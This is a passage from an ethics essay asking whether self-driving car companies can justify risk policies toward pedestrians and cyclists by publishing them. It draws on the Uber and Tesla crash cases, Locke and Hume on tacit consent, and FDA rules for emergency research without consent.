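In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes manager responsible for driver assistance and active safety, seemed to announce a policy of protecting customers first. He told *Car and Driver* that if at least one person can certainly be saved, the car should save the person inside. He reasoned that these situations are so complex that a car might sacrifice its occupants and still fail to save the people outside. He also said that nearly all the engineering work went into preventing such situations.

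Newspapers reported that a Mercedes would run over a child rather than swerve. Daimler, the parent company, responded that the magazine had quoted von Hugo out of context and that the company had made no decision in favour of occupants. It added that neither programmers nor automated systems have the right to weigh the value of human lives.

Daimler disowned the policy within days. If disclosure made such a policy legitimate, the company could have stood by von Hugo's remark. People who would never buy a Mercedes had learned that its cars might put their safety second, and they could do very little about it. Daimler's denial didn't answer von Hugo's reasonable point about uncertainty, though. A car driving between a truck and a cyclist must take some position, so its software divides the risk between them even if nobody at the company decided how.

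The German government had just appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The commission published twenty rules in June 2017. In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and weighing victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

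The ban on setting off victims seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries. One way to reconcile them is to look at when the choice is made. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who will get hurt, and a rule that prevents injuries may lower everyone's risk. When a car is about to hit two people, swerving into a third would sacrifice a particular person for the others. The 30-centimetre shift falls in between, because everybody knows it will injure cyclists but not which ones.

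The last part of the rule, which is clearer, forbids a car from saving its passenger by mounting the pavement and hitting someone there. It is harder to say whether cyclists in traffic are "involved", since they use the road but create little of the danger.

### Kauppinen's argument

Kauppinen draws on the ethics of self-defence to argue for a similar priority. In that field, a person is liable to a harm if she has done something that made her lose her right not to suffer it, so the harm does not wrong her. She need not deserve the harm or even be to blame. Lawyers usually use "liable" differently, to mean that someone has to pay.

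In Kauppinen's example *Reckless*, Tom, Dick and Harry race home from a party and jump over a wall in front of Ricky's truck. It is too late for her to brake, so she can either hit the three men or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer towards Sven, although that would put one life at risk instead of three, because the three men created the danger for a bit of fun and Sven should not have to bear the risk for them.

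A second example changes only the reason the men are in the road. Three marathon runners follow misleading signs off the course and jump over a barrier in front of a car, believing with good reason that the road is closed to traffic. Here Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the single pedestrian, because all four people are equally innocent and the numbers can decide. The runners caused the danger as directly as the three partygoers did, so he needs more than causation. A person is at least minimally responsible for a risky situation if:

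1. she was in a position to know that her action carried a non-negligible risk of creating it;
2. she could have done something else without unreasonable cost to herself or others;
3. she acted voluntarily.

The runners fail the first condition. If Tom, Dick and Harry had been running from a terrorist attack, they would have failed the second.

Kauppinen then turns to a careful owner, Jerry, whose well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control in freak circumstances. It can hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry is not to blame, but he chose to travel in a heavy, fast machine among unprotected people, he should have known this could go wrong, and he could have done something else. Kauppinen concludes that the programmer, who owes neither of them special loyalty, should by default direct more of the risk towards Jerry. Since a careful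 user's liability is low, he suggests that the car might draw lots, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of risking Jerry's life rather than Janey's.

The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object to holding users responsible in this way. Jerry did exactly what every other user does and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may clear Jerry of blame, but somebody has to bear the harm, and it is fairer for that to be the person whose choice created the risk. This is persuasive if the only alternative is for Janey to bear it. It would be less persuasive if all users could share the harm, but insurance only lets them share financial losses, not a death.

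Janey also chose to be in the park, so she might seem to have helped create the situation too. Kauppinen answers that the risk of sunbathing there was negligible, whereas the risk of operating a car near people is not. But the chance that any one careful trip will end in a choice between two lives is also tiny. The better reason for treating them differently seems to be that Jerry, unlike Janey, brought something dangerous.

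A third objection is that morality cannot require people to give up their own lives. Kauppinen leaves open whether a human driver may refuse to steer into the ravine, but the programmer is not in the car and so would not be giving up their own life. He also thinks it is unacceptable to let owners choose a setting that guarantees their own survival. Accepting a tiny chance of dying to spare a stranger demands much less than accepting almost certain death.

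The argument is harder to apply to passengers who did not choose to travel by car. If Jerry's six-year-old daughter is in the back seat, she is as innocent as Janey, and steering into the ravine risks two lives instead of one. Kauppinen considers only a single user for simplicity, but cars often carry children.

Cars also can't reliably distinguish reckless partygoers from lost runners. Kauppinen concedes this and suggests that human drivers might take over where collisions with people are likely, even though this would probably cause more accidents overall. The default in favour of outsiders avoids the problem, because a car can detect who is inside it without judging anyone's state of mind.

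In the invented town, Kauppinen's default counts in favour of policy Q. Compared with policy P, Q would prevent fifteen deaths a year among pedestrians and cyclists, but twenty-five more car occupants would die. Kauppinen accepts that a large enough reduction in overall harm can sometimes justify infringing people's rights, so he could still prefer P. He gives no formula for deciding whether saving three people outside the cars justifies the deaths of five occupants.

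### Can publication make a pedestrian responsible?

A company might try to use Kauppinen's three conditions against the people its cars hit. The first requires only that a person was *in a position to know* of the risk, and publishing the policy can put people in that position. A cyclist who reads one of the company's posters about policy P and then rides to work takes the risk knowingly, and in a sense voluntarily. By this reasoning, he is no longer in Janey's situation.

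The first condition perversely favors the company when its cars are more dangerous and its posters more prominent, because it is then harder for a cyclist to claim that the risk was negligible or that he could not have known about it. If knowledge were enough, the company could make people responsible for their own injuries by clearly warning them of a serious danger.

Under the second condition, the cyclist is not responsible for the risk, however well he understands it. He could avoid the cars only by staying off the streets, which is an unreasonable burden.

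The same condition can also protect users. A blind woman who can get to her doctor only by self-driving taxi has no reasonable alternative either, so Kauppinen's argument gives much less reason to direct the danger at her.

Sometimes people do have a good alternative. Suppose the company builds a footbridge over a fast road and puts up signs explaining that its cars cannot stop in time there. Someone who ignores the bridge and runs across on a dare meets all three conditions. Both the signs and the bridge matter here. The same signs would not make a pedestrian responsible if the bridge were a kilometre away, or if it had steps and he used a wheelchair.

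Who decides which alternatives are reasonable depends on who has power. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how American motoring interests in the 1920s popularised the word "jaywalker" and promoted rules that confined pedestrians to crossings. People who had used the street freely were now treated as obstructions. A car company with enough influence could repeat this by announcing where it expects pedestrians to be and treating anyone elsewhere as reckless.

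### Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed her. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, published its findings in 2019. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then at other moments as a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't properly predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

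They had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay took up most of that time. The Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber relied on the test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in, and the investigators found that her phone had distracted her.

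The one-second delay was a decision policy that reduced the risk and discomfort of needless braking for people in the car and behind it, but increased the risk to anyone in front of it. If Uber had announced this policy throughout Tempe, along with the fact that its software did not account for pedestrians between crosswalks, Herzberg could have used the information. The nearest crosswalk was about 360 feet away, so she arguably had a reasonable alternative. The investigators also listed where she crossed among the contributing factors.

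Even so, the announcement would have been a poor defence. She crossed where a paved path ran across the median, although signs told pedestrians not to use it. People cross roads between crosswalks every day, and Uber's engineers could have designed for that instead of warning against it. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the main cause and called Uber's safety culture inadequate.

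Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. A prosecutor later found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Naibel Benavides

Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, was on a date with Dillon Angulo on 25 April 2019. They were standing next to a parked Chevrolet Tahoe by a rural road in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving home in his Tesla with Autopilot on. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple. Benavides died and Angulo was badly hurt.

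Tesla had told McGee a good deal. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists sixteen passages from the owner's manual. In one, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, only on highways and limited-access roads, and never where there might be pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla warned that ignoring this could cause death. Each time McGee switched Autosteer on, the screen displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over.

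The car also penalised inattention with a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot. McGee had 23 of these in three months. He frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) counts one audible and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. One warning was that the cruise control would not brake, because he was pressing the accelerator.

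McGee never read the manual. He admitted he knew he was responsible for driving safely, but he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. Judge Beth Bloom therefore refused to treat the danger as obvious. A jury could find that ordinary drivers did not know how dangerous it was to rely on Autopilot, even though everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. She also noted that the on-screen messages gave instructions without mentioning injury or death. She added that the risks might be hard to find in a manual on a touchscreen (Stempel, 2025).

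Florida courts let bystanders sue a manufacturer for failing to warn the user. But a user who hasn't read a warning usually can't blame an accident on its wording. Tesla argued that the claim by the people McGee hit therefore failed, because McGee, the driver, hadn't read the manual. If Tesla was right, bystanders could lose this kind of claim because of a driver's failure to read a warning.

The claim for defective design does not have this weakness. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla should have geofenced Autopilot so that it would not run on roads it was not designed for. The manual said not to use Autosteer on a road like this one, but the car did not prevent McGee from doing so. Geofencing would have enforced Tesla's own rule whether or not he had read it. The car had also detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither warned him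 nor braked.

Tesla argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It says emergency brakes that reacted to objects outside the lane would sometimes stop the car needlessly and cause other collisions. It also argues that McGee was telling the car to go by pressing the accelerator, and that he would have driven just as badly without Autopilot.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards against Tesla as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

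McGee's conduct, including his disregard of the warnings, did affect what the victims could collect from Tesla. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, and Tesla owes him compensation only for its 33 per cent share. He would have to look to McGee for the other $46.9 million, and few drivers have that much money. A company's warnings to its customer can therefore reduce what it owes a stranger, even though the stranger never agreed to anything, by making the customer look worse. (Benavides's side had already settled with McGee for an undisclosed sum.)

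Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, business groups backed Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that makers need not warn of obvious dangers and that such verdicts will discourage new safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

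Tesla may still win, but its case depends on the car's design, the driver's conduct and the fairness of the trial, not on anything Benavides or Angulo had read or accepted.

### Every driver does the same

A defender of the car company can reply that human drivers don't ask for consent either. A woman who drives to the supermarket exposes hundreds of people to a small risk of death without their agreement. If that wronged them, nearly all driving would be wrong, and so would flying a plane over a village. It seems unreasonable to require consent for self-driving cars when nobody has ever required it for human drivers.

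This reply is right that people may impose some risks on strangers without their consent, so the company does not need 300,000 signatures from the pedestrians and cyclists of the invented town. But in this reply, publishing the policy plays no part in justifying the risk. If the woman's drive to the supermarket is permissible, it is permissible even though she has not published her driving habits on a poster.

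The reply also leaves open how much risk people may impose, and on whom. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that the answer depends on whether the risk is reciprocal. Two motorists who meet on a road endanger each other about equally, so neither has a special complaint about the risk. A pilot endangers the people under his flight path far more than they endanger him, so Fletcher thought he should compensate them if he crashes into their houses, even if he flew carefully. Drivers and pedestrians are more like the second case, because drivers endanger pedestrians far more than pedestrians endanger them.

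Human drivers need a licence and insurance and have to keep to speed limits, and German law makes a car's holder pay for harm the car causes even when the holder is not at fault. A company that defends itself by pointing to ordinary driving has to accept comparable conditions, including the duty to pay.

A company that writes driving software is also choosing for many cars at once. Some human drivers pass too close to cyclists and others leave plenty of room, so a cyclist's risk averages out over the drivers he meets. If one company's software drives every car in town, and it drifts towards the bicycle lane when passing a truck, the cyclist faces the same risk each time. But one software update could also correct every car, which nobody can do with 700,000 motorists.

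Human drivers killed thirty people on foot or bicycle a year, and Policy P kills forty. Even if the company may impose as much risk on strangers as human drivers did, it still has to justify the ten additional deaths. The fifty lives it saves inside the cars might justify them, but the fact that human drivers never asked permission does not.

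## Public notice in place of consent

Suppose the company in the invented town adds a line to its posters: "If you use the streets after 1 March, you accept policy P." On 2 March nearly all of the 300,000 people who walk and cycle go out as usual. The company concludes that they have agreed to the policy and that it no longer needs to justify putting strangers at risk. If this reasoning worked, the company could get the consent of third parties without ever dealing with them.

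### Locke's highway

The philosopher John Locke faced a similar problem in justifying government. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he held that only a person's own consent can subject him to any earthly power, yet most people never swear allegiance. He argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether he owns land there, takes a lodging for a week, or is "barely travelling freely on the highway".

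Locke's example of the traveller suits a car company's case well, but he limited what it proves. The traveller's obligation ends when he leaves, and it doesn't make him a member of the society, because membership requires an express promise. Locke also thought that a father can't bind his children by any agreement, so a ten-year-old who cycles to school hasn't consented.

The larger difficulty is that Locke used the traveller's consent to explain only a duty to obey the law. The laws that bind the traveller also protect him from everyone else on the road. On this theory, a cyclist in the invented town has tacitly accepted the speed limit and the rules about who goes first at a junction. He hasn't accepted policy P, because a company's poster isn't a law. He might have accepted it if the town's legislators had adopted it, but then its legitimacy would come from their authority rather than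 from the poster.

### The man carried aboard asleep

David Hume thought that living in a country doesn't show consent to its government. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), he argues that a poor peasant or artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Hume says we might as well claim that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep freely accepts the captain's authority by staying on board, when he would drown if he jumped off. The town's pedestrians are in much the same position, except that they were there before the cars arrived.

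Hume also thinks that a person can give implied consent only if he believes the matter depends on his choice. A cyclist who reads the poster but still rides to work because he has to be there at nine doesn't believe this.

Hume also gives the example of a usurper who rules for ten years without a revolt. If living quietly under a ruler is consent, then people who detest the usurper have consented to him, and they consent to the lawful prince as soon as he returns. Similarly, the people of the town would go to work under policy P, policy Q, or a policy twice as deadly as either, so we can infer almost nothing from this about which policy they accept.

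Hume did allow one fairly good case of tacit consent, a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and laws. The town might have a few people like this, such as a retired couple who compared two towns, read policy P, and chose the town that has it because they drive everywhere and like its low death rate for car occupants. If a car later hits one of them while they are walking, the company has a real argument that they consented. But that argument covers only informed newcomers, and only until the company changes the policy.

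He called consent the best foundation of government where it exists, but doubted that philosophers gain much by inventing it. He thought people should obey the government because society couldn't survive otherwise. Someone who says instead that people promised to obey must then explain why people should keep promises, and will end up appealing to the needs of society anyway. The company could likewise argue that policy P is good for the town, without pretending that anyone agreed to it.

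### When silence counts

Silence does sometimes amount to consent. Edward recounts an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons, in which somebody announces at a board meeting that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 am instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has tacitly consented to the new time. Simmons set five conditions for silence to count in this way, and a policy on a car company's website would have trouble with all of them:

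1. It must be perfectly clear that consent is called for, and the person must be aware of this, according to the passage quoted in IAPSS's *tacit consent individual will and political obligation*. Someone who has never visited the website doesn't know that anybody has asked him anything. Even a visitor would probably take the page for information.
2. People must have a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and must know how to do it. A company rarely offers pedestrians such a period, and a customer contact form doesn't tell them that filling it in would count as a refusal.
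3. People must know when the time for objecting ends. If a software update can change the policy overnight, a resident who said nothing in March may have "accepted" a different policy by April.
4. Objecting must be reasonably easy. Sending an email is easy, but staying off the streets is not.
5. Objecting must not have extremely bad consequences for the person who does it. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* recalls his example of a board whose members must cut off an arm at the elbow to object. Losing a job because you can't cross the road to get there is less gruesome, but it is still far too high a price.

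The company could fix most of this. Suppose it writes to every household, allows ninety days for replies, and encloses a prepaid card for anyone who wants to refuse. Of the 300,000 people who walk or cycle, 12,000 send the card back. The board in Simmons's example could respond to an objection by moving the meeting back to Thursday. But the company can't apply policy P only to the other 288,000 people, because everybody uses the same streets and the cars can't identify who sent a card.

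If the company goes ahead regardless, the cards made no difference, and people who stayed silent because they expected this did not agree to anything. If it gives up because 12,000 people refused, or because one did, then no town will get a new form of transport. The company might give objectors a tag that tells its cars to leave them more room, but a car that moves away from a tagged cyclist may move closer to an untagged one. It might also let the majority decide. That could be a good way for a town to choose, but it needs a justification other than consent, since the 12,000 have not consented.

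Some philosophers are more favourable to tacit consent. In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) drops Locke's idea that people consent by living somewhere and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. In *Consent ain’t anything*, Di Nucci argues that the absence of dissent is enough for consent, provided that people are in a position to know what is going on and are able to dissent. He applies this to organ donation, where it fits well. In a country that presumes willingness to donate, an adult who has heard about the register can refuse with a short form, which protects their own organs whatever anyone else does. The website gives pedestrians no comparable way to refuse. In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. On that reading, one angry letter from a cyclist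 should be enough to rebut the presumption.

Reading a notice and carrying on may not be consent, even when the notice is clear. In an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, retold in *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, a park has a notice saying that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. People who read it and go in typically mean to enjoy the park, not to take on an obligation. They may still have to follow the rules, but presumably because whoever runs the park has the authority to set them, whereas a car company has no such authority over the streets.

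### Research on patients who can't answer

Medicine has a rule that seems to let public notice replace consent. A motorcyclist who is unconscious and bleeding heavily in a rescue helicopter can't consent to a trial of a new treatment. But if researchers always excluded patients like her, doctors would have to go on guessing how to save them.

Since 1996, American researchers have been able to enrol such patients without their consent. Under section 50.24 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, a review board may approve a trial of this kind only if:

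- the patients' lives are in danger, the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial is necessary to find out what works;
- the patients can't consent because of their condition, treatment has to start before anyone could consent for them, and there is no reasonable way to identify them in advance;
- the patients themselves stand to benefit directly, animal and other preclinical studies support this, and the risks are reasonable compared with those of their condition and the standard treatment;
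- the researchers could not practicably run the trial if they had to get consent from everyone.

A doctor who has no other part in the trial must agree that it meets these conditions. The researchers must also work out how soon treatment has to begin, and use whatever time they have to look for someone legally authorised to consent for the patient. If they can't find one, they must try to reach another family member and ask whether he or she objects.

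The rule adds several protections for patients as a group. Before the trial starts, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where they will run it and from which the patients will come. They must also publicly disclose their plans, the risks and the expected benefits. An independent committee monitors the data. As soon as feasible after enrolment, somebody must tell the patient or her family what happened and that she may leave the trial without penalty. After the trial, the researchers must publish the results and the patients' demographic characteristics.

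A board that rejects a trial under the rule must explain why in writing. The sponsor must then send the explanation to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, and to any other board it asks to review much the same trial. This makes it harder for a sponsor to keep applying to different boards until one approves the trial.

FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011) describes community consultation as a two-way discussion that the board must consider before it decides, and public disclosure as a one-way transfer of information. The FDA does not think a community can consent for its members, or that consulting it can substitute for asking the patient. It does not require an opt-out, such as a bracelet for people who don't want to take part, but it encourages researchers to help people avoid research they would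 object to.

The FDA also sets a fairly high standard for disclosure. A legal notice isn't enough, even if researchers also write to specialist doctors and tell hospital staff. The agency suggests mailings to households, advertisements, radio interviews, and translations into local languages.

So even under this rule, publicity doesn't count as consent. The case for enrolling the motorcyclist is that she may die, the existing treatments are poor, the new one might help her, and nobody can ask her in time. If any of those conditions is missing, the researchers can't make up for it with more publicity.

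### What the patients had heard

The PAMPer trial tested whether giving plasma, the liquid part of blood, in rescue helicopters would help injured patients at risk of bleeding to death. In 2012 and 2013 the researchers publicised the trial through radio, newspapers, websites, YouTube videos, flyers and calls to random telephone numbers. Anyone who didn't want to take part could ask for an opt-out bracelet. The trial enrolled 501 patients between 2014 and 2017, and plasma reduced the death rate by 9.8 percentage points.

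For *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey on exception from informed consent enrollment* (2020), Campwala, Guyette and colleagues phoned patients from the Pittsburgh site and relatives who had signed for them. They completed 93 interviews, covering 70 of the site's 169 patients. None of the 93 people recalled hearing about the trial through the publicity or had known that they could opt out.

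Forgetting may account for some of this. The interviews took place about six years after the publicity, and nearly half of those interviewed didn't remember that they or their relative had been in the trial. But a bracelet protects only people who remember to get one and wear it, so the advertisements didn't help people who saw them and then forgot.

About 90 per cent of the patients and relatives were nevertheless glad that they or their relative had been enrolled, and 88 per cent agreed with doing so without consent. This is good evidence that the researchers did roughly what most of these people wanted, but it is probably weaker than it looks, because only about a quarter of the surviving patients with working contact details gave an interview. Relatives took part for only nine of the 41 Pittsburgh patients who had died.

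The answers also depended on how the trial turned out. When the interviewer explained that plasma had saved lives, the share who accepted enrolment without consent in their own case rose from 88 to 95 per cent. When she asked them to imagine that it had made no difference or done harm, the share fell to 80 per cent. Real consent would have existed before the helicopter landed, and no later result could have changed it, so the interviews seem to have measured something closer to gratitude.

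Eight of the 93 said they would have opted out if they had known how. Asking for consent matters most for these eight, since the other 85 would probably have ended up in the trial anyway. The publicity was supposed to give such people a way to refuse, but it reached none of the eight.

Such ignorance doesn't seem unusual. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* (Lecouturier, Rodgers and colleagues, 2008) describes an American survey of 530 emergency department patients and visitors. Only 5 per cent knew of any research of this kind in their community. Yet 45 per cent thought that consultation and public notice were a reasonable substitute for a patient's consent, though the FDA itself doesn't claim that they are.

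### Who answers the surveys

Researchers often consult a community by surveying it, and send the results to a public file at the FDA. In *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019) reviewed all 15,958 pages of the file and found surveys for 27 of 41 trials, with answers from 42,448 people.

| What the survey asked about | Approved | Opposed |
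|---|---|---|
| Research without consent in principle | 58.4% | 24.8% |
| Enrolling a family member | 68.6% | 21.4% |
| Enrolling the respondent | 73.0% | 15.7% |
| Running the trial in the community | 86.5% | 7.7% |

The widest gap in the table is between the question about people's community and the question about the principle. Both ask people to decide for others, so a dislike of doing that, which is one possible explanation for the differences, doesn't seem to explain this gap. The wording also varied a great deal. Some surveys asked whether people would "want" to be in the trial and others whether they would "be okay" with it, and not everyone answered all four questions.

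A board that sees only the 86.5 per cent figure will get a very different impression from one that sees only the 58.4 per cent figure. The FDA has never said how much approval is enough. A car company could likewise choose to ask residents whether they are willing to have self-driving cars in their town. It would probably get less approval if it asked whether the cars may put cyclists in more danger, without their consent, to protect the people inside.

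The surveys also underrepresented the people most likely to end up in the trials. African Americans made up 16.7 per cent of American respondents but 29.3 per cent of the patients in American trials whose race the researchers recorded. Men made up 43 per cent of respondents and 66 per cent of patients. The surveys therefore probably overstated support for the trials among these groups. The odds of approving in principle of research without consent were about 30 per cent lower for every ten percentage points more African Americans in a group of respondents. That figure compares whole groups, so we can't infer from it how individuals answered, but it is a good reason to survey more of the people at risk.

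The invented town would have this problem even with a perfectly representative survey. Most residents travel only by car, and policy P makes them much safer. They could give the policy a large majority even if every pedestrian and cyclist opposed it.

### Publicity as a check on researchers

The RSI trial compared ketamine and etomidate, two drugs that doctors commonly use to sedate critically ill patients before putting in a breathing tube. Lewis, Israel and colleagues (2026) report in *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice for Intubation* that the trial's social media advertisements had 1,211,929 views and cost $8,291. In the busiest six months, 16,635 people visited the trial's website. At the five hospitals that counted clicks, about 14 in every 1,000 views led to a click. These numbers measure the publicity's reach, but they don't show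 whether any of the 2,365 patients knew about the trial before they arrived at the hospital.

The researchers also surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms, and held nine town halls with 156 people and nine small-group sessions with 82. They used this feedback to rewrite documents for patients and change how staff were trained to approach families. At a session for Black community members, participants urged the researchers to work actively to earn trust, given the history of abusive research on Black Americans. Six patient investigators also had full votes on the trial's steering committee. This went well beyond the rule, which doesn't require researchers to involve patients or the community while a trial is running.

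The difference between informing the public and listening to a few people was even greater at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which planned another trial of sedatives. Smischney, Pannu and colleagues (2018), in *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research*, report that nobody came to their first public notification meeting. The video they then made had 481 views, so the effort to inform the public was close to a complete failure.

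In four focus groups, 27 people said, unprompted, that patients should be able to withdraw their data afterwards. The clinic's review board also thought the trial unethical unless patients got some choice of this kind. Withdrawals conflicted with the FDA's requirements and could have biased the results if patients who did badly were more likely to withdraw. In the end the researchers kept the data collected before they told patients about the trial, but let patients or their representatives withdraw data from any later study procedures.

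Publicity and consultation therefore seem much better as a check on researchers than as a form of consent. The motorcyclist can't consent to a trial she has never heard of, but she can still be protected if other people read the plan and question it. The FDA says a board may exclude a group whose members object, if researchers can identify them, or refuse to allow a trial in a community that objects strongly. If the board approves the trial over some people's objections, it should record its reasons.

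Lecouturier and colleagues mention another supposed benefit, that researchers won't propose a trial if they expect the public to disapprove. This is plausible but hard to confirm, since abandoned plans don't appear in the FDA's file. Researchers can also easily consult people without learning much. Lewis and colleagues say that 92 per cent of those surveyed agreed with or were indifferent to enrolling patients without consent, so we can't tell from this figure how many agreed. They also didn't count the changes they made in response to feedback.

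### PolyHeme

The most controversial trial under the rule shows that the check can come too late. Between 2003 and 2006, the American company Northfield Laboratories tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute it made from human haemoglobin, on bleeding patients at 29 trauma centres. In the ambulance, patients got either PolyHeme or salt water. Since ambulances generally didn't carry blood, there was a good case that the existing treatment was unsatisfactory.

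But patients on PolyHeme could go on receiving it for up to twelve hours after they reached hospital, where the other patients got real blood. In 2006 the ethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued in an open letter to review boards that this stage did not meet the conditions for proceeding without consent, because hospitals had a satisfactory treatment. Senator Charles Grassley called for an investigation into why the FDA had approved a protocol that gave patients a blood substitute when blood was available, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA’s Emergency Research Regs Will Update “Community Informed Consent”*. Defenders of the trial replied that stored blood has dangers of its own and may contribute to organ failure. That was a good reason to study the substitute, but a weaker reason to keep studying it without consent once patients were in a hospital that had blood.

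The trial included public consultation. Feldman and colleagues list 2,993 survey responses for it in the FDA's file, 500 of them from calls to random numbers. This consultation had no bearing on the objection from Kipnis and his colleagues, which was about whether the patients needed the experimental product. It would have done much to answer them if public notice could replace consent.

In 2009 the investigators reported that 13.4 per cent of patients assigned to PolyHeme had died within thirty days, compared with 9.6 per cent of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and the FDA did not approve the product. These deaths don't show whether it was wrong to enroll the patients, because nobody knew the results when the trial began.

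Outsiders could see the flaw because the trial's design was public, which counts in favour of disclosure. But they objected only after the review boards had approved the trial and most of the patients were already in it. The FDA held a public hearing on emergency research that October. FDAnews' *Public Comments Suggest Changes to Rule on Emergency Exceptions to Informed Consent* reports that community consultation was the most discussed suggestion for improvement in the written comments on the agency's draft guidance. Better consultation might have exposed the problem with PolyHeme sooner, but a board would still have had to act on it.

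### What a published AI policy usually lacks

A car company could argue that it deserves a similar exception because nobody can say in advance which cyclist its cars will hit, just as nobody can say which motorcyclist will need plasma. But pedestrians aren't already dying when they meet the car, and the company has months to talk to them before it launches. Policy P also fails the requirement that the people exposed have a prospect of direct benefit, at least for pedestrians and cyclists, because more of them die under it. Policy Q would come closer to meeting this requirement.

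The company would also have to do much more than publish. When an AI company merely posts its decision policy on a website, these safeguards are usually missing:

- An independent board has the power to reject the policy before anyone is exposed to it, and other boards learn of the rejection.
- The company consults the people most at risk while it can still change the policy.
- An independent committee watches the injuries as they occur, with access to the company's data.
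- The company tells injured people, or their families, what part the policy played.
- It publishes the results afterwards, good or bad, including who was harmed.

For self-driving cars, crash reports to the American road safety regulator provide part of the last item. Most victims would not already know the fourth item. A cyclist with a broken leg, for example, may know that a car hit him but not that the manufacturer's policy had brought the car closer to him.

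The hospital with the stroke model could adopt most of these safeguards without much trouble. Before choosing between the two settings, it could consult stroke survivors and their families about them, since they are most likely to understand the effects of a missed stroke. Doctors from another hospital could review the strokes the model misses and recommend a change if there are more than expected. The RSI trial's consultation and publicity cost about $18,800 per hospital, excluding the coordinating centre's work, which is very little compared with the price of a second scanner.

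## Benefit to everyone in advance

A car company that can't show that anyone agreed to its policy can still try to show that nobody has a reason to object. Suppose its cars make everyone in town less likely to die on the road, including people who will never ride in one. A cyclist who complains that nobody asked him is then complaining about a change that makes him safer. This may be the company's best argument, since it covers children, visitors and everyone else who never saw a poster.

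The argument needs a strict condition. If r_i is person i's yearly risk of death, then

$$r_i(\text{with the policy}) \le r_i(\text{without it}) \quad \text{for every person } i$$

These are ex ante risks, meaning people's chances of being harmed before anyone knows whom the cars will hit. A policy can therefore meet the condition even if some people die under it. But it fails if it raises even one person's risk, however much safer it makes everyone else.

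### The two policies compared

The deaths in the invented town translate into these yearly risks:

| | In a car | On foot or bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Policy P | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Policy Q | about 1 in 15,600 | 1 in 12,000 |

Policy P cuts deaths from 100 to 60 but does not benefit everyone in advance, because it makes walking and cycling more dangerous. Policy Q cuts deaths only to 70 but meets the test, because it makes both safer. A company could truthfully advertise P as a 40 per cent cut in road deaths, but pedestrians would be wrong to conclude that they were safer.

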